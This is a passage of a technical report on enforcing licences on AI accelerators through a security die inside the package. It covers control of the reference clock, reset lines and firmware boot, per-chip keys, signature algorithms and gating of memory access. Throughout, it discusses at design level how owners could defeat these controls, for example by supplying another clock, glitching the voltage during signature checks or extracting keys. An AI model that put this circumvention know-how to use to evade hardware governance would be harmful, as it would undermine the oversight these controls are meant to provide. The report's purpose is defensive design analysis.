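In two of its Tegra mobile processors, NVIDIA used a design that depends even less on the reference. The clock for the fast processor cores comes from a free-running oscillator connected to the cores' own supply rail, according to the Linux kernel's *NVIDIA Tegra124 DFLL FCPU clocksource*. In *clk*, a note on the driver, NVIDIA engineer Tynkkynen explains that the supply voltage directly sets the oscillator's speed. A control circuit compares that speed with a 51-megahertz reference and adjusts the voltage to correct it. The oscillator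 can also run without this correction, according to the Linux kernel's *clk-dfll.c*. In that mode, removing the reference would probably not stop the cores, although removing another of the control circuit's clock inputs might. This evidence concerns mobile processors, so it doesn't settle how a data-centre GPU would behave.

Intel's laptop processor was designed to let the board turn off its reference clock, but only after signals on the processor's pins have made it stop its internal clocks. The processor keeps its working state throughout. A security die that simply cut the reference clock during a computation would skip these steps.

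No maker of AI accelerators appears to have published what its chips do when the reference clock disappears. The parties to an agreement would have to test each model at power-on and under load, and repeat the tests for each new generation. They should measure whether the chip is still computing rather than trust its status signals. For example, Lattice Semiconductor's *How does the Clock Data Recovery (CDR) Loss of Lock pin* describes an indicator that still shows a locked clock after the reference clock has stopped, because the circuit that updates the indicator needs the reference clock to count.

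Even if the compute die always stops when it loses its reference clock, the owner can supply another one. Servers normally include a 100-megahertz clock, and the signal carries nothing that identifies its source. Some commercial clock chips, including one described by Texas Instruments (2024), can also hold their output close to the right frequency after losing their own input.

The security die would therefore have to generate the reference clock inside the package, with its own oscillator, and send it to the compute die over a wire that never reaches the board. It would also have to control every other reference that the compute die's core clock could use. To get around this, an owner would have to open the package, but would need to reach only one or a few connections, as with the phase-locked loop's supply rail.

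### Supplying the fast clock

The security die could instead contain the phase-locked loop and send the fast clock to the compute die. An ordinary compute die makes its own fast clock, so the designer would have to remove its phase-locked loop and any fallback oscillator.

The security die could count clock cycles without relying on the compute die, so it could enforce a cap on use as well as an expiry date. Petrie chose cycles as the measure for the firmware design because they are the closest proxy for time on the chip.

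The difficulty is timing. At 2 gigahertz, a cycle lasts 500 picoseconds. In that time a result has to leave one flip-flop, pass through the logic and settle at the next. Designers therefore limit skew, the difference between the times when the same tick reaches different places. An allowance of 5 per cent comes to

500 ps × 0.05 = 25 ps

A signal in a package travels at roughly half the speed of light, or 0.15 millimetres per picosecond, so it covers 3.75 millimetres of wire in 25 picoseconds. The largest die that a lithography machine can normally print in one exposure is 33 millimetres long. A tick would take 220 picoseconds to travel that far, almost half the cycle. The package designer would have to match the lengths of the clock wires to within a few millimetres or add adjustable delays. The thin wires in an interposer need tighter matching, because their resistance slows the signal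 further.

The compute die's own clock network uses some or all of the 25-picosecond allowance. *Design Space Exploration of Backside Clock Meshes* (2026) simulated 10,000 random manufacturing variations of a small processor core in a 2-nanometre process. With a conventional clock tree, the worst skew was 42 picoseconds, well over the allowance. With a mesh of clock wires on the back of the die, it was 8.6 picoseconds, which would leave about 16 for the package, enough for 2.5 millimetres of wire. A whole compute die is much larger than that core, and *PALS* (2020) points out that a clock tree's skew between neighbouring circuits grows in proportion to the chip's diameter.

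Designers can relax the requirement by not running the whole package in step. A constant delay between dies does no harm if each die takes its clock at a single point and the links between dies send a clock alongside the data. Each die still needs a clean clock signal. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023), a survey of processors that fill an entire wafer, warns that sending a clock over long distances adds jitter, or random variation in the timing of the ticks. Bringing the clock in vertically shortens its path but can put it close to the voltage regulators, whose noise may contaminate the signal. A security die that handled both power and clock would have the same noise problem.

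The survey also describes a working approach from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois. One die at the edge makes a fast clock from a slower reference, and circuits in every die pass it to neighbouring dies. The clock runs at up to 350 megahertz, where an allowance of 5 per cent of the clock period is 143 picoseconds, which is easier to meet. A faulty die could break the chain, so dies away from the edge can take the clock from any of four directions.

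Faster shared clocks look feasible in simulation. Taskin's *Resonant Rotary Clock Synchronization* presents designs that distribute a clock of about 8 gigahertz across a 42-by-20-millimetre interposer. *Clock Delivery Network Design and Analysis* models a 64-core system with clock networks in both the interposer and the chiplets, and finds that these networks use up to 16 per cent less power than the clock network of an equivalent single die. A patent application, *Multi-Chiplet Clock Delay Compensation* (2023), proposes measuring how long the clock signal takes to pass through each chiplet's clock tree and delaying the signal to compensate. All of this work assumes that the chiplets' designers want them to share a clock.

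The timing margin only partly protects the control, because an owner who opened the package could feed in a slower clock. At 500 megahertz, the same 5 per cent is 100 picoseconds, so the timing error in the replacement wiring could be four times larger and the accelerator would still run at a quarter of its normal speed.

### Holding the reset or power-good line

A reset line puts a chip's circuits into a known starting state, and the chip can't begin normal work while the line is active. A power-good line shows that the power supplies are stable enough for the chip to start. The security die could keep the reset line active or the power-good line inactive until it had a valid licence.

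Controlling the clock or reset is electrically the simplest way to stop the compute die. In the Open Compute Project's standard, the host's power-good line switches on the accelerator module's voltage regulators. The reference clocks then start, and the module reports that its own supplies are stable. At least 100 milliseconds later, the board releases the module's main reset line. A low voltage on that line holds the module in reset, so with suitable wiring, a security die that lost power would leave the accelerator in reset.

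An owner can imitate a reset or power-good signal with a steady voltage, which is even easier to provide than a clock. The lines in the standard run through the module's connectors, so the security die would need equivalent lines inside the package. In the standard, holding back the power-good signal cuts off the module's supply, so it is a form of power control. Holding the reset line affects only the circuits that the compute die's designer chose to make respond to it.

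A reset also erases more of the chip's state than stopping the clock does. In Intel's laptop processor, a reset empties the caches without saving recent changes to main memory, whereas stopping the clock in the specified order preserves the processor's state. But a reset also makes the chip restart, so the security die could use it to force a new firmware check.

### Slowing and restarting

Lowering the clock frequency is a safer way to slow a chip than lowering its voltage, because each circuit gets more time to finish.

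External signals can already slow existing accelerators. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026) describes a "power brake" signal that cuts a GPU's core clocks by a factor of two or more, and Dell's *PowerEdge* advises owners of H100 servers that an active power brake may explain poor performance. The Open Compute Project's standard adds two wires that select normal power or one of three levels of reduction. A security die could drive these wires without changing the compute die. However, the response is built into the accelerator, and an owner could disconnect the wires and hold them at the signal level for normal operation.

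The security die could also switch the clock on and off. Intel's laptop processor does this when it overheats, stopping its core clocks half the time, and software can set them to run only an eighth of the time. If the security die supplied the fast clock, it could skip any share of the pulses.

Switching the reference is slower, because the loop has to relock each time the reference returns. Intel allowed 30 microseconds for relocking in 2004 (54,000 cycles at 1.8 gigahertz) and halved that in a later mobile processor. Efinix's *Reset Timing* gives 0.5 to 0.75 milliseconds for a loop in a reconfigurable chip. These delays matter if the security die switches the reference often, for example to hold a chip to 1 per cent of its performance by supplying the reference for 1 millisecond in every 100. Relocking would take up 3 per cent of the running time at 30 microseconds, but at least half at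 the speed Efinix gives.

A chip still uses power after its clock stops, because current leaks through its transistors. Intel's 1.5-gigahertz processor could draw up to 21 amperes while running and up to 11.1 with its reference clock stopped. The proportion will differ in a modern accelerator, but anyone checking from outside whether the chip has stopped can't expect its power use to fall to zero.

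In NVIDIA's Tegra design, the clock oscillator runs from the same rail as the logic, so lowering the voltage automatically slows the clock. A security die that controlled the voltage might therefore be able to slow such a chip without crashing it. Lowering the voltage this way would not be safe on a chip with a fixed clock.

### Why links and memory have their own clocks

A GPU has many clocks because its parts have different performance needs, as envytools' *Clock management* explains. NVIDIA's *Discrete GPU* lists the memory clock and the main core clock as separate settings. A link has to run at the same rate as the device at its other end, even when the core slows down because of heat. HBM also needs a steady clock for its transfers, and its cells lose their data unless they are refreshed regularly.

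A security die that stopped only the core clock could leave the links and memory running. But if one reference clock feeds several phase-locked loops, withholding it could also break the connection to the host and cause HBM to lose its contents. Only the designer can say for certain which loops share a reference clock.

Separate clocks also make the effect of throttling less predictable. When a large language model generates text for a few users at a time, memory bandwidth often limits its speed more than arithmetic does. Halving the core clock while the memory runs at full speed could then reduce output by much less than half. Training usually does far more arithmetic for each byte it reads, so it would tend to slow down more.

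### The keyed clock enable

A compute die will run on any suitable clock, so an owner can replace the reference clock. Replacing it would not help if the compute die had a keyed clock enable, a circuit that blocks the clock until it has checked a cryptographic message.

Stopping the compute die's clock would mostly use familiar parts. Chips already contain clock gates, small circuits that save power by stopping the clock in idle regions. The designer could connect these gates to checking circuits like those in Petrie's off-switch. Petrie suggests using the checks to block operations such as addition or the routing of data, but allows other choices as long as the chip cannot function properly without the blocked part, a condition the clock clearly meets.

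The exchange would follow the usual licence cycle, but the security die would act as the authoriser, signing the checking circuit's nonces only while its own licence was valid. Each signed message would open the gates for a fixed number of clock cycles, and they would then close unless another message had arrived. The checking circuit would need its own small oscillator because it has to work before the rest of the die has a clock.

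If each message allowed 10¹² cycles, a compute die running at 1.8 gigahertz would need a new message about every nine minutes. The security die could hold a licence that lasts a week, and the compute die would still stop within about nine minutes of losing contact with the security die.

The clock gates have to come after the point where the compute die selects its clock source, so that they block a limp-mode clock or a free-running oscillator as well as the normal fast clock. This solves the main problem with withholding the reference clock, which is that the compute die can keep running on one of those other sources.

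To get past the gates, an owner would have to forge a signature, steal a key or interfere with the compute die itself. Petrie notes that most common circuit-editing tools cannot resolve the features on chips made with processes below 7 nanometres. One gate at the root of the clock tree would still give an attacker a single target, so the designer should spread the gates and their checks over many branches. Petrie estimates that 10,000 checking circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100-sized die. An attacker might also disturb the voltage to try to make a circuit skip its check, but this is usually unreliable against one circuit and would have to succeed against thousands.

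The security die's signing key is a weakness, because anyone who extracted it could imitate the die. Petrie's main design avoids this problem by giving only the authoriser a private key. Using a different key in every package, as Petrie recommends for any secret stored on a chip, would limit the damage to one accelerator. Alternatively, the security die could hold no secret and pass on licences signed by the authoriser. It would then do little more than relay messages, since the compute die would do the enforcement.

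Either way, the control relies on circuits inside the compute die, which outsiders find hard to audit. The die's designer could leave part of it ungated or include a hidden command that opens every gate. Petrie proposes that auditors check the layout for paths that bypass the security circuits, then take apart and image a sample of finished chips.

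## Can it decide whether the compute die boots, and with which firmware?

A compute die can't do useful work until it loads its firmware, and leading accelerators already check the firmware's cryptographic signature before running it. A security die could add its own approval to that check. But firmware is data, which an owner can copy far more easily than a power supply or a clock, so this control works only if the compute die's own start-up code rejects firmware that the security die hasn't approved. The control also needs a way to stop chips that are already running, because a start-up check doesn't affect them.

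### Secure boot, step by step

Designs vary, but secure boot usually works like this:

1. The die comes out of reset, and a small management processor starts running code from read-only memory. The manufacturer fixes this code, called the boot ROM, in the die itself, so nobody can change it later.
2. The boot ROM copies the first piece of firmware from a flash memory chip outside the die into memory inside it.
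3. The firmware comes with a public key. The boot ROM calculates the key's hash, a short fingerprint, and compares it with a hash that the manufacturer stored in the die's fuses. A fuse is a tiny link that a chip can blow once and never restore.
4. If the hashes match, the boot ROM uses the key to check the signature on the firmware.
5. The boot ROM compares the firmware's version number with a minimum held in other fuses, and rejects anything older.
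6. The die runs the firmware, which checks and loads the next piece in the same way. Later pieces set up the clocks and memory and accept work from the host computer.

The boot ROM copies the firmware before checking it. If it checked the firmware in the flash chip and then ran it from there, an owner could switch the contents between the check and the run.

The version check stops an owner from going back to firmware that the manufacturer signed before adding a restriction. Petrie calls the stored minimum a ratchet, because it can only go up. Any signed release above the minimum will still run, so an owner who stops updating can exploit one flawed release indefinitely. In 2021, for example, NVIDIA limited how fast one of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally published a test driver that removed the limit.

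An owner can also attack the signature check physically. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common method is to replace the firmware and disturb the supply voltage during the check, so that a bad signature passes. Designers can defend against this by repeating the important steps and comparing the results. Moving the voltage regulators into the package should also help, because the owner would no longer control the last stage of the supply.

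An accelerator runs many pieces of firmware. Petrie and Aarne cite reports of 10 to 40 small processors on each NVIDIA GPU, and some of them power a system processor that has access to everything on the chip. On Linux servers, NVIDIA's driver loads that system processor's firmware from the host computer's disk. A security die that guarded only the flash chip would miss this firmware, so the die has to approve every piece in the chain.

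### Why a valid signature is not enough

The manufacturer's signature shows that firmware is genuine, but not that the owner is still licensed to run it. Suppose the security die supplies the firmware and stops when the licence expires. The owner probably has a copy, because manufacturers distribute firmware updates as ordinary files. If the compute die can load firmware from anywhere else, such as a second flash chip or the host computer, the owner can supply that copy. The boot ROM will accept its valid signature and start the compute die.

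The boot ROM must therefore require something that a copied file can't contain. It could generate a new nonce at each start, as in the licence cycle, and send it to the security die with the firmware's hash. If the owner's licence is valid and the hash is on an approved list, the security die signs the nonce and hash together. The boot ROM then checks this second signature against the security die's public key, which the package assembler would have recorded in the compute die's fuses.

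The same exchange controls which firmware runs. The list of approved versions needs only about 32 bytes per version. The parties to an agreement could remove a version once they learned of a flaw in it. They could also approve different firmware for different owners, such as a version that limits how many accelerators can work together. Firmware can apply much finer limits than a power switch because it already manages the chip's work.

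But a hash only identifies a piece of firmware and doesn't show what the firmware does. To find out, the parties would need to read the source code, then compile it themselves to confirm that it produces the approved file, and few accelerator designers would want to share their source code.

Only the compute die's designer can put the approval check in the boot ROM. The designer could instead put it in the first updatable piece of firmware, which would be quicker because the die would not have to change, but the control would be weaker. The ratchet would have to block every earlier release, and every later release would have to keep the check. If the designer ever signed a release without the check, by mistake or on a government's orders, any chip that accepted that release would no longer be under the control. With the check in the boot ROM, the designer's signature alone would never be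 enough to boot the die.

### Four roles for the security die

The security die could store the firmware in place of the flash chip. It would need several megabytes of memory that keeps its contents without power. Chipmakers can build such memory more easily in older manufacturing processes, which are also the ones a state could most plausibly run in a trusted factory. The compute die might need no changes if its normal flash connection led to the security die. However, an unmodified compute die would also accept a genuine copy of the firmware from any other source it can load from.

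A smaller security die could leave the firmware in an ordinary flash chip and check the traffic between that chip and the compute die. It would verify the stored firmware before letting the compute die read it. It would also have to compare each block with a stored hash as the compute die reads it, in case the owner changed the flash chip's contents after the first check. This takes little time, since reading 4 megabytes takes 80 milliseconds at 50 megabytes a second, a plausible speed for such a connection. The weak point is the wiring, which has to stay inside the package so that an owner can't easily connect another flash chip directly to the compute die.

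Sending the firmware over the die-to-die link would remove the flash connection. The compute die's boot ROM would wait for the security die to deliver the firmware, and the designer would have to remove every other way of loading it. This would take more design work than the two storage arrangements. It still wouldn't be enough on its own, because someone who opened the package could attach a different sender with a genuine copy of the firmware. The boot ROM would need to check the sender's identity as well as the firmware's signature.

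Finally, the security die could release a decryption key. The manufacturer would encrypt the firmware, and the owner could keep the encrypted file anywhere. At start-up the security die would give the compute die the key, typically 32 bytes, if the licence was valid. This option needs the least storage and no control over the flash chip. The encryption is unlikely to be the weak point, and an attacker would do better to steal the key. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview sped up an attack on AES, the standard cipher for this kind of work, by 200 to 800 times. But the attack covers only seven of the ten rounds in AES-128 and is still impractical.

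### Shared keys and separate keys

If every chip of one model uses the same decryption key, an attacker has to extract it only once. They can then publish the key or the decrypted firmware, and every owner can run that firmware without a licence. Updating the key protects future releases, but chips will keep accepting the old firmware until their ratchets go up.

Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, guesses that extracting a private key from a TPM, the security chip in many computers, costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. At $20,000 per extraction, attacking 10,000 accelerators would cost $20,000 in total, or $2 each, if they all share a key, and $200 million if each has its own. The $200 million figure would fall as attackers got faster with practice, but they would still have to work on each chip.

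Even if each of 10,000 accelerators has its own key, the manufacturer can use one firmware file for all of them. It encrypts the firmware once with a random key, then encrypts that random key separately for each accelerator. At 40 bytes each, the encrypted keys take up 400 kilobytes.

This protects the accelerators only if each compute die's boot ROM rejects any firmware that wasn't decrypted using the key assigned to that die. Attackers who break into one package get the decrypted firmware, which is the same for every package. A boot ROM that also accepted unencrypted firmware with a valid signature would run it. The two dies also need to encrypt the key with fresh random data each time they exchange it, or the owner could record the encrypted key during a licensed start and replay it later.

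With those checks in place, keeping the firmware secret adds little control. Requiring a signed approval for each boot provides the same control and leaves no secret in the compute die for an attacker to extract. Encryption would still help a manufacturer hide its code from competitors, which may make the manufacturer more willing to cooperate.

Private signing keys can leak too. In 2023 criminals published files stolen from the computer maker MSI, including private keys for signing firmware. A computer that checks the firmware's signing key against a hash in its fuses can't simply switch to a new key. Designers can prepare for this by storing hashes for several keys and adding fuses that can cancel each key separately.

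### Roots of trust in use today

Data centres already use separate chips to control how other chips start. According to NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 NVL, which Petrie quotes, an external device authenticates the GPU's firmware and also provides rollback protection and key revocation. Google's Titan chip, which the company described in 2017, sits between a server's flash chip and the first management processor to start. It checks the firmware and then signals that the rest of the machine can leave reset.

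Both examples show that one chip can keep another from booting until the second chip's firmware passes a check. But Google owns its servers and has no reason to rewire them, whereas a security die has to work even if the owner tries to defeat it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that companies don't typically design commercial security features to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware.

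Two open-source projects offer parts that outsiders can inspect. OpenTitan, which Google and the engineering company lowRISC launched with other partners in 2019, is a complete design for a root-of-trust chip and would be a natural starting point for a security die. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced in 2022, is a block that designers put inside their own processors. A compute die with a block like Caliptra could require the security die's approval from the first moments of start-up. NVIDIA and AMD both design accelerators, so they are already familiar with the idea of an open root of trust inside the compute die. Auditors would still have to confirm that the designer connected the block properly and left no other way to start the die.

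In the Semiconductor Engineering article *Securing Chiplet-Based Platforms*, Rambus, which sells security circuits to chip designers, describes an arrangement similar to a security die. A main security chiplet sets the start-up rules for the package and decides which identities and firmware versions to accept. The package enters privileged states only when the required chiplets have started with approved firmware. But every other chiplet, including an accelerator, also has a smaller root of trust that enforces that chiplet's secure boot.

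Rambus sells both kinds of circuit, so it has a commercial reason to recommend one for every die, but the technical argument is sound. A central die can't determine what a neighbouring die is running unless a trusted circuit inside that die reports it, and it can't block bad firmware at that die's boot ROM unless the ROM takes part.

### Firmware licensing since 2024

CNAS's version, proposed in January 2024, would put a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence. Owners would then have to install security fixes rather than stay on a flawed release. CNAS judged that leading chips already had many of the parts needed, but estimated that their makers would need 18 months to 4 years, mainly to make the hardware resist or reveal tampering.

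Petrie looked for a quicker option in a firmware update, which could also reach chips already sold, and estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, a more robust version six months, and deployment about a year. The change is probably simpler than the mining limit on NVIDIA's gaming cards, because the firmware doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of work.

Petrie suggests recording used licences in spare fuses, but there may be only tens or hundreds of these fuses. If each licence used one fuse and lasted 10¹⁵ clock cycles, like the example licence, five years of continuous running would use about 237 fuses. The authoriser could save fuses by issuing longer licences.

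Petrie's design also lets the manufacturer bypass the regulator. The regulator's public key sits in firmware that the manufacturer signs, so the manufacturer could sign a new release that replaces the key or removes the licence check. Petrie notes that an employee could do this too. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, which guards against one of them losing its key but doesn't stop the manufacturer from changing the firmware. Relying on the manufacturer may be acceptable for export controls, when one government regulates its own companies. A rival state would want the authoriser's key in the boot ROM or fuses, or in a separate security die.

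Later proposals kept the idea, with more modest goals for firmware. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) supports periodic authorisation through firmware to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but doesn't expect perfect security. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* adds the option to let an unlicensed chip continue at reduced capacity. In April 2025, a year after Petrie's proposal, Petrie and Aarne still said only that licensing firmware may be possible for existing accelerators. Petrie's off-switch design later moved the check from firmware to circuits spread across the compute die.

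### Reaching a chip that is already running

A boot check runs only when the chip starts. If the licence expires a day later, the chip keeps working until it restarts, and the owner can take care to prevent that.

Hardware faults wouldn't restart chips often enough to solve the problem. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Even if every interruption had forced one chip to restart, each chip would have restarted about once every 5.8 years on average. Petrie's firmware design would give owners another reason to avoid restarts, because a chip loses the unused part of its licence when it powers down.

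The remedy is to make each approval temporary. When the security die approves a start, it also sets a timer that runs from the security die's own oscillator. A new licence extends the timer while the chip is running, so a lawful owner sees no interruption. If the timer runs out, the security die activates the compute die's reset line. The compute die returns to its boot ROM, gets no approval, and stays stopped. Once new licences stop, an owner can keep the chip running for at most the length of the last licence, plus the length of any renewals they have stockpiled.

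The reset has to reach every processor that matters. Chips often have partial resets, which restart one block while others keep running, and some of these resets skip checks to save time. If the main management processor kept its old firmware through the reset, the reset would accomplish nothing. Semiconductor Engineering's *From Monolithic SoCs To Chiplets*, also by Rambus, requires every chiplet to prove its identity again after a reset or a loss of power. The reset wire also has to stay inside the package. If the designer won't provide a full reset, firmware control would depend on the security die being able to cut the compute die's power long enough to erase its working state.

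Firmware could instead monitor the timer and halt the chip itself, as in Petrie's licensing design. The package would then need no reset wire, but the control would rely on firmware that may have been running for months on an owner's machine. Secure boot checks the firmware only as the chip loads it, so an owner who later exploits a bug to change the running copy can disable the countdown, and the boot ROM won't detect the change until the next start. With an outside timer, the changed firmware can run only until the licence expires, unless the owner can get a new one.

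A licensed chip would still need an occasional restart to load new firmware. If the security die required an update every three months, as Petrie and colleagues suggest for guarantee processors, and each restart took ten minutes, the chip would lose 40 minutes a year, or 0.008 per cent of its time. The data centre could restart its chips in groups, so the restarts themselves would take up little computing time.

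### Signature algorithms fixed in silicon

All of these checks fail if someone can forge signatures. An attacker who could work out the authoriser's private key from its public key could issue licences for every chip without opening any packages. Going by Petrie and Aarne's estimates for design and replacement, a signature algorithm that designers choose today for a boot ROM would have to resist this attack for roughly four to eight years.

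Events in 2026 suggest that this requirement is demanding. In July, Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme then under consideration for a US standard. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model halved the scheme's key strength in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. SC Media adds that the attack recovered a key for HAWK-256, a version meant to challenge researchers, in under four hours on one server. HAWK's developers then withdrew it from the competition, according to *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse*. No production system was using HAWK, but a chip designer who had adopted it early, perhaps for its compact signatures, would have been unable to change the boot ROMs.

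ML-DSA, a US standard for signatures that resist quantum computers, has fared better. Its security rests on problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems much faster than earlier methods when the structures are extremely large. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) explains that the standards use structures of small, fixed sizes, so the result doesn't weaken them in practice. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that breaking the smallest version of ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, though the panel expects the attack to improve. On 3 December NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it remained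 confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

Older algorithms are the more immediate worry. In early December, the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to speed up the same transition. Its announcement, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), mentions discoveries by AI companies that affect some systems in use, but doesn't name the affected algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda works backwards from the agency's list of algorithms to look for and concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the common P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier has since heard from a reliable source that P-256 is broken,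 though Schneier doubts that the discovery exposes working systems.

This is hardest to fix in hardware. Garrett notes that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and RSA-2048, an older algorithm that is much slower at signing. The owner of such a computer can at least choose between the two or keep keys elsewhere, but neither is possible with a security die that has one fixed algorithm and is sealed inside an accelerator package.

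The table compares three signature algorithms that a designer might consider. The sizes come from the published standards.

| Algorithm | Security rests on | Public key | Signature | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with P-256 | Elliptic curves | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | Probably broken or much weakened (Valsorda) |
| ML-DSA-87 | Structured lattices | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | No practical attack, but CIRG expects the new one to improve |
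| SLH-DSA-128s | Hash functions | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | Neither the lattice nor the elliptic-curve results apply |

The larger sizes are not a major obstacle, because the fuses need to hold only a hash of the public key, and 8 kilobytes is small compared with several megabytes of firmware. Checking a hash-based signature such as SLH-DSA mostly means running one hash circuit many times, which suits a small die. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* also lists an April 2026 draft of further SLH-DSA versions for keys that sign a limited number of messages. These versions would suit a manufacturer that signs a few firmware releases a year better than an authoriser that signs billions of licences.

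Designers could protect the boot ROM by requiring two signatures based on different mathematics, such as ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, so that a forger would have to break both. CIRG encourages such combinations. The boot ROM must require both signatures, because a chip that accepts either is only as secure as the weaker one. Valsorda makes a similar point about the internet, where upgrading achieves little until systems stop trusting the old keys. However, the parties would have to look after two private keys, and losing every copy of either would stop any new approvals.

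The alternative is to make the algorithm replaceable. NIST (2025) calls this crypto agility, the ability to change algorithms while systems stay secure and keep working, and applies it to hardware and firmware as well as software. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) treats agility as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm. For example, the security die could hold its licence-checking code in rewritable memory and load a new version when the old algorithm's security came into doubt.

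However, a fixed algorithm still has to check the replacement, or an attacker could install a checker that approves everything. The parties would therefore have to install the replacement before the fixed algorithm failed, and use a ratchet to stop owners from going back to the old code. Auditors would also have to examine the update process and who may use it, which undermines the case for a small, simple die. For a die that only checks licences, two fixed algorithms are probably better. If both failed, the parties would have to retire the accelerators or give up on controlling them this way.

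## Can it control access to high-bandwidth memory?

An accelerator can do little useful work without its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is much harder for an owner to replace than a clock signal or a power supply. But a leading accelerator moves more than 20 terabytes a second between its memory and its compute dies, and a security die that handled all that data could not be small or simple. A small security die could more practically operate locks in chips that already carry the data, most likely the base dies of the memory stacks.

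### How a compute die reaches its memory

When a core needs data that isn't in a nearby cache, it sends a request to a memory controller. Yogananda and Li (2026), in *Beyond Host-Side Control*, study where designers should put that controller. In the usual arrangement it is on the compute die, and a request goes like this:

1. The controller works out from the address which channel, bank, row and column hold the data.
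2. It waits until the bank is free, then issues commands to open the row and read or write the column, spacing them to meet the memory's timing rules.
3. An interface circuit at the edge of the compute die, called a PHY, sends the commands across the interposer to a matching PHY in the HBM base die.
4. The base die passes them up through vertical wires to the right memory die. The data use the same route.

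The controller also handles maintenance, such as refreshing the memory cells so that they keep their contents.

An HBM4 stack, the current generation, has 32 independent channels and 2,048 data wires. At 8 gigabits a second per wire, that gives

2,048 × 8 Gb/s ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 2 TB/s

AMD's MI455X has twelve memory stacks, and so about 24,600 data wires. An owner would have to remake thousands of microscopic connections inside a finished package to reconnect the memory around a security die, compared with only one or a few to replace a clock.

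Checking every request would need a lot of circuitry. At 20 terabytes a second and 64 bytes a request, the number of checks is

20 × 10¹² ÷ 64 ≈ 312 billion a second

No single circuit could make all these checks, but they can be divided among the 384 channels of twelve stacks. Each channel would then need about 814 million checks a second, or slightly less than one per cycle at 1 gigahertz. Yogananda and Li model HBM4 transfers of 32 bytes, which would double the rate.

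To enforce a licence, the security die can check it once and leave the memory open until the licence expires. It needs to check each memory request only for finer rules, such as limiting a workload to part of the memory.

The control could go in five places:

| Position | What it can block | Who would build it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate die between the compute die and HBM | All HBM traffic | Package designer | Heat, area and delay |
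| Die that already holds the memory controllers | All HBM traffic | Accelerator designer | Auditing a large, secret design |
| HBM base die | All traffic to one stack | Memory maker | Every stack needs a lock |
| Active interposer | All traffic that crosses its circuits | Interposer maker | Untested at HBM speeds |
| Memory supply or reset line | Operation of the whole stack | Package designer | Few connections to bypass |

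### A separate die in the data path

The interlock that Petrie and Aarne place on the accelerator's data path could be a block inside the accelerator die, a chiplet near it, part of the HBM, or a separate relay or switch on the network. The closer it is to the accelerator die, the faster it has to be. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its HBM, compared with 900 gigabytes over NVLink, which connects it to other GPUs, and 128 gigabytes over PCIe, the standard connection to the rest of the server.

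If an interlock routes every wire between the compute die and HBM through the security die, no memory traffic can bypass it. This addresses the objection by Williams and colleagues that a security chiplet can monitor only the traffic that reaches it. The security die still can't monitor what happens inside the compute die's caches.

The cost is high. Yogananda and Li put the energy of a standard HBM interface at 0.9 picojoules per useful bit. A die in the middle makes the data cross a second interface, which at 20 terabytes a second adds

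160 × 10¹² bits/s × 0.9 × 10⁻¹² J ≈ 144 W

The die would also need two PHYs for every stack, one on each side. In their model each PHY is 8 millimetres wide and 2.5 deep, so twelve stacks would need 24 PHYs, covering 480 square millimetres and taking up 192 millimetres of edge. The largest die that a lithography machine can normally print has a perimeter of only about 118 millimetres, so the package would need several security dies, perhaps one per stack.

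Splitting the work this way does ease another concern, about bandwidth. *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of the interposer design that Williams and colleagues favour. Nabeel and colleagues note that a separate security chiplet could do the checking if all traffic passed through it, but that this central position might limit bandwidth. Using one die per stack avoids a central point, but auditors would have to inspect twelve dies in each package.

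Delay is less of a problem than heat. Yogananda and Li simulated a narrow link between the compute die and a controller in the HBM base die. A link with a delay of 10 nanoseconds each way added 20 to 23 nanoseconds to a memory access and reduced bandwidth by at most about half a per cent. To maintain bandwidth despite the delay, the accelerator needs more requests in progress at once. At 20 terabytes a second, an extra 20 nanoseconds means another 400 kilobytes in transit, or 6,250 requests of 64 bytes. When the simulated delay rose to 40 nanoseconds each way, the system ran out of places to hold requests, and sequential reads slowed to between 84 and 93 per cent of their normal speed.

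They included no security checks, which would add their own delay. A standard HBM interface also tolerates little extra delay, because the controller expects data a fixed number of cycles after each read command. If a security die added delay, the compute die's designer would therefore have to change the controller's timing or redesign the memory interface.

Ansari noted in April 2026 that published work had not addressed how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through a guarantee processor. Yogananda and Li's figures provide a partial answer, for memory only. They suggest that memory access could stay fast, but that the die would be much larger than the small circuit that makes a separate security die easy to audit.

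### Dies that already hold the memory controllers

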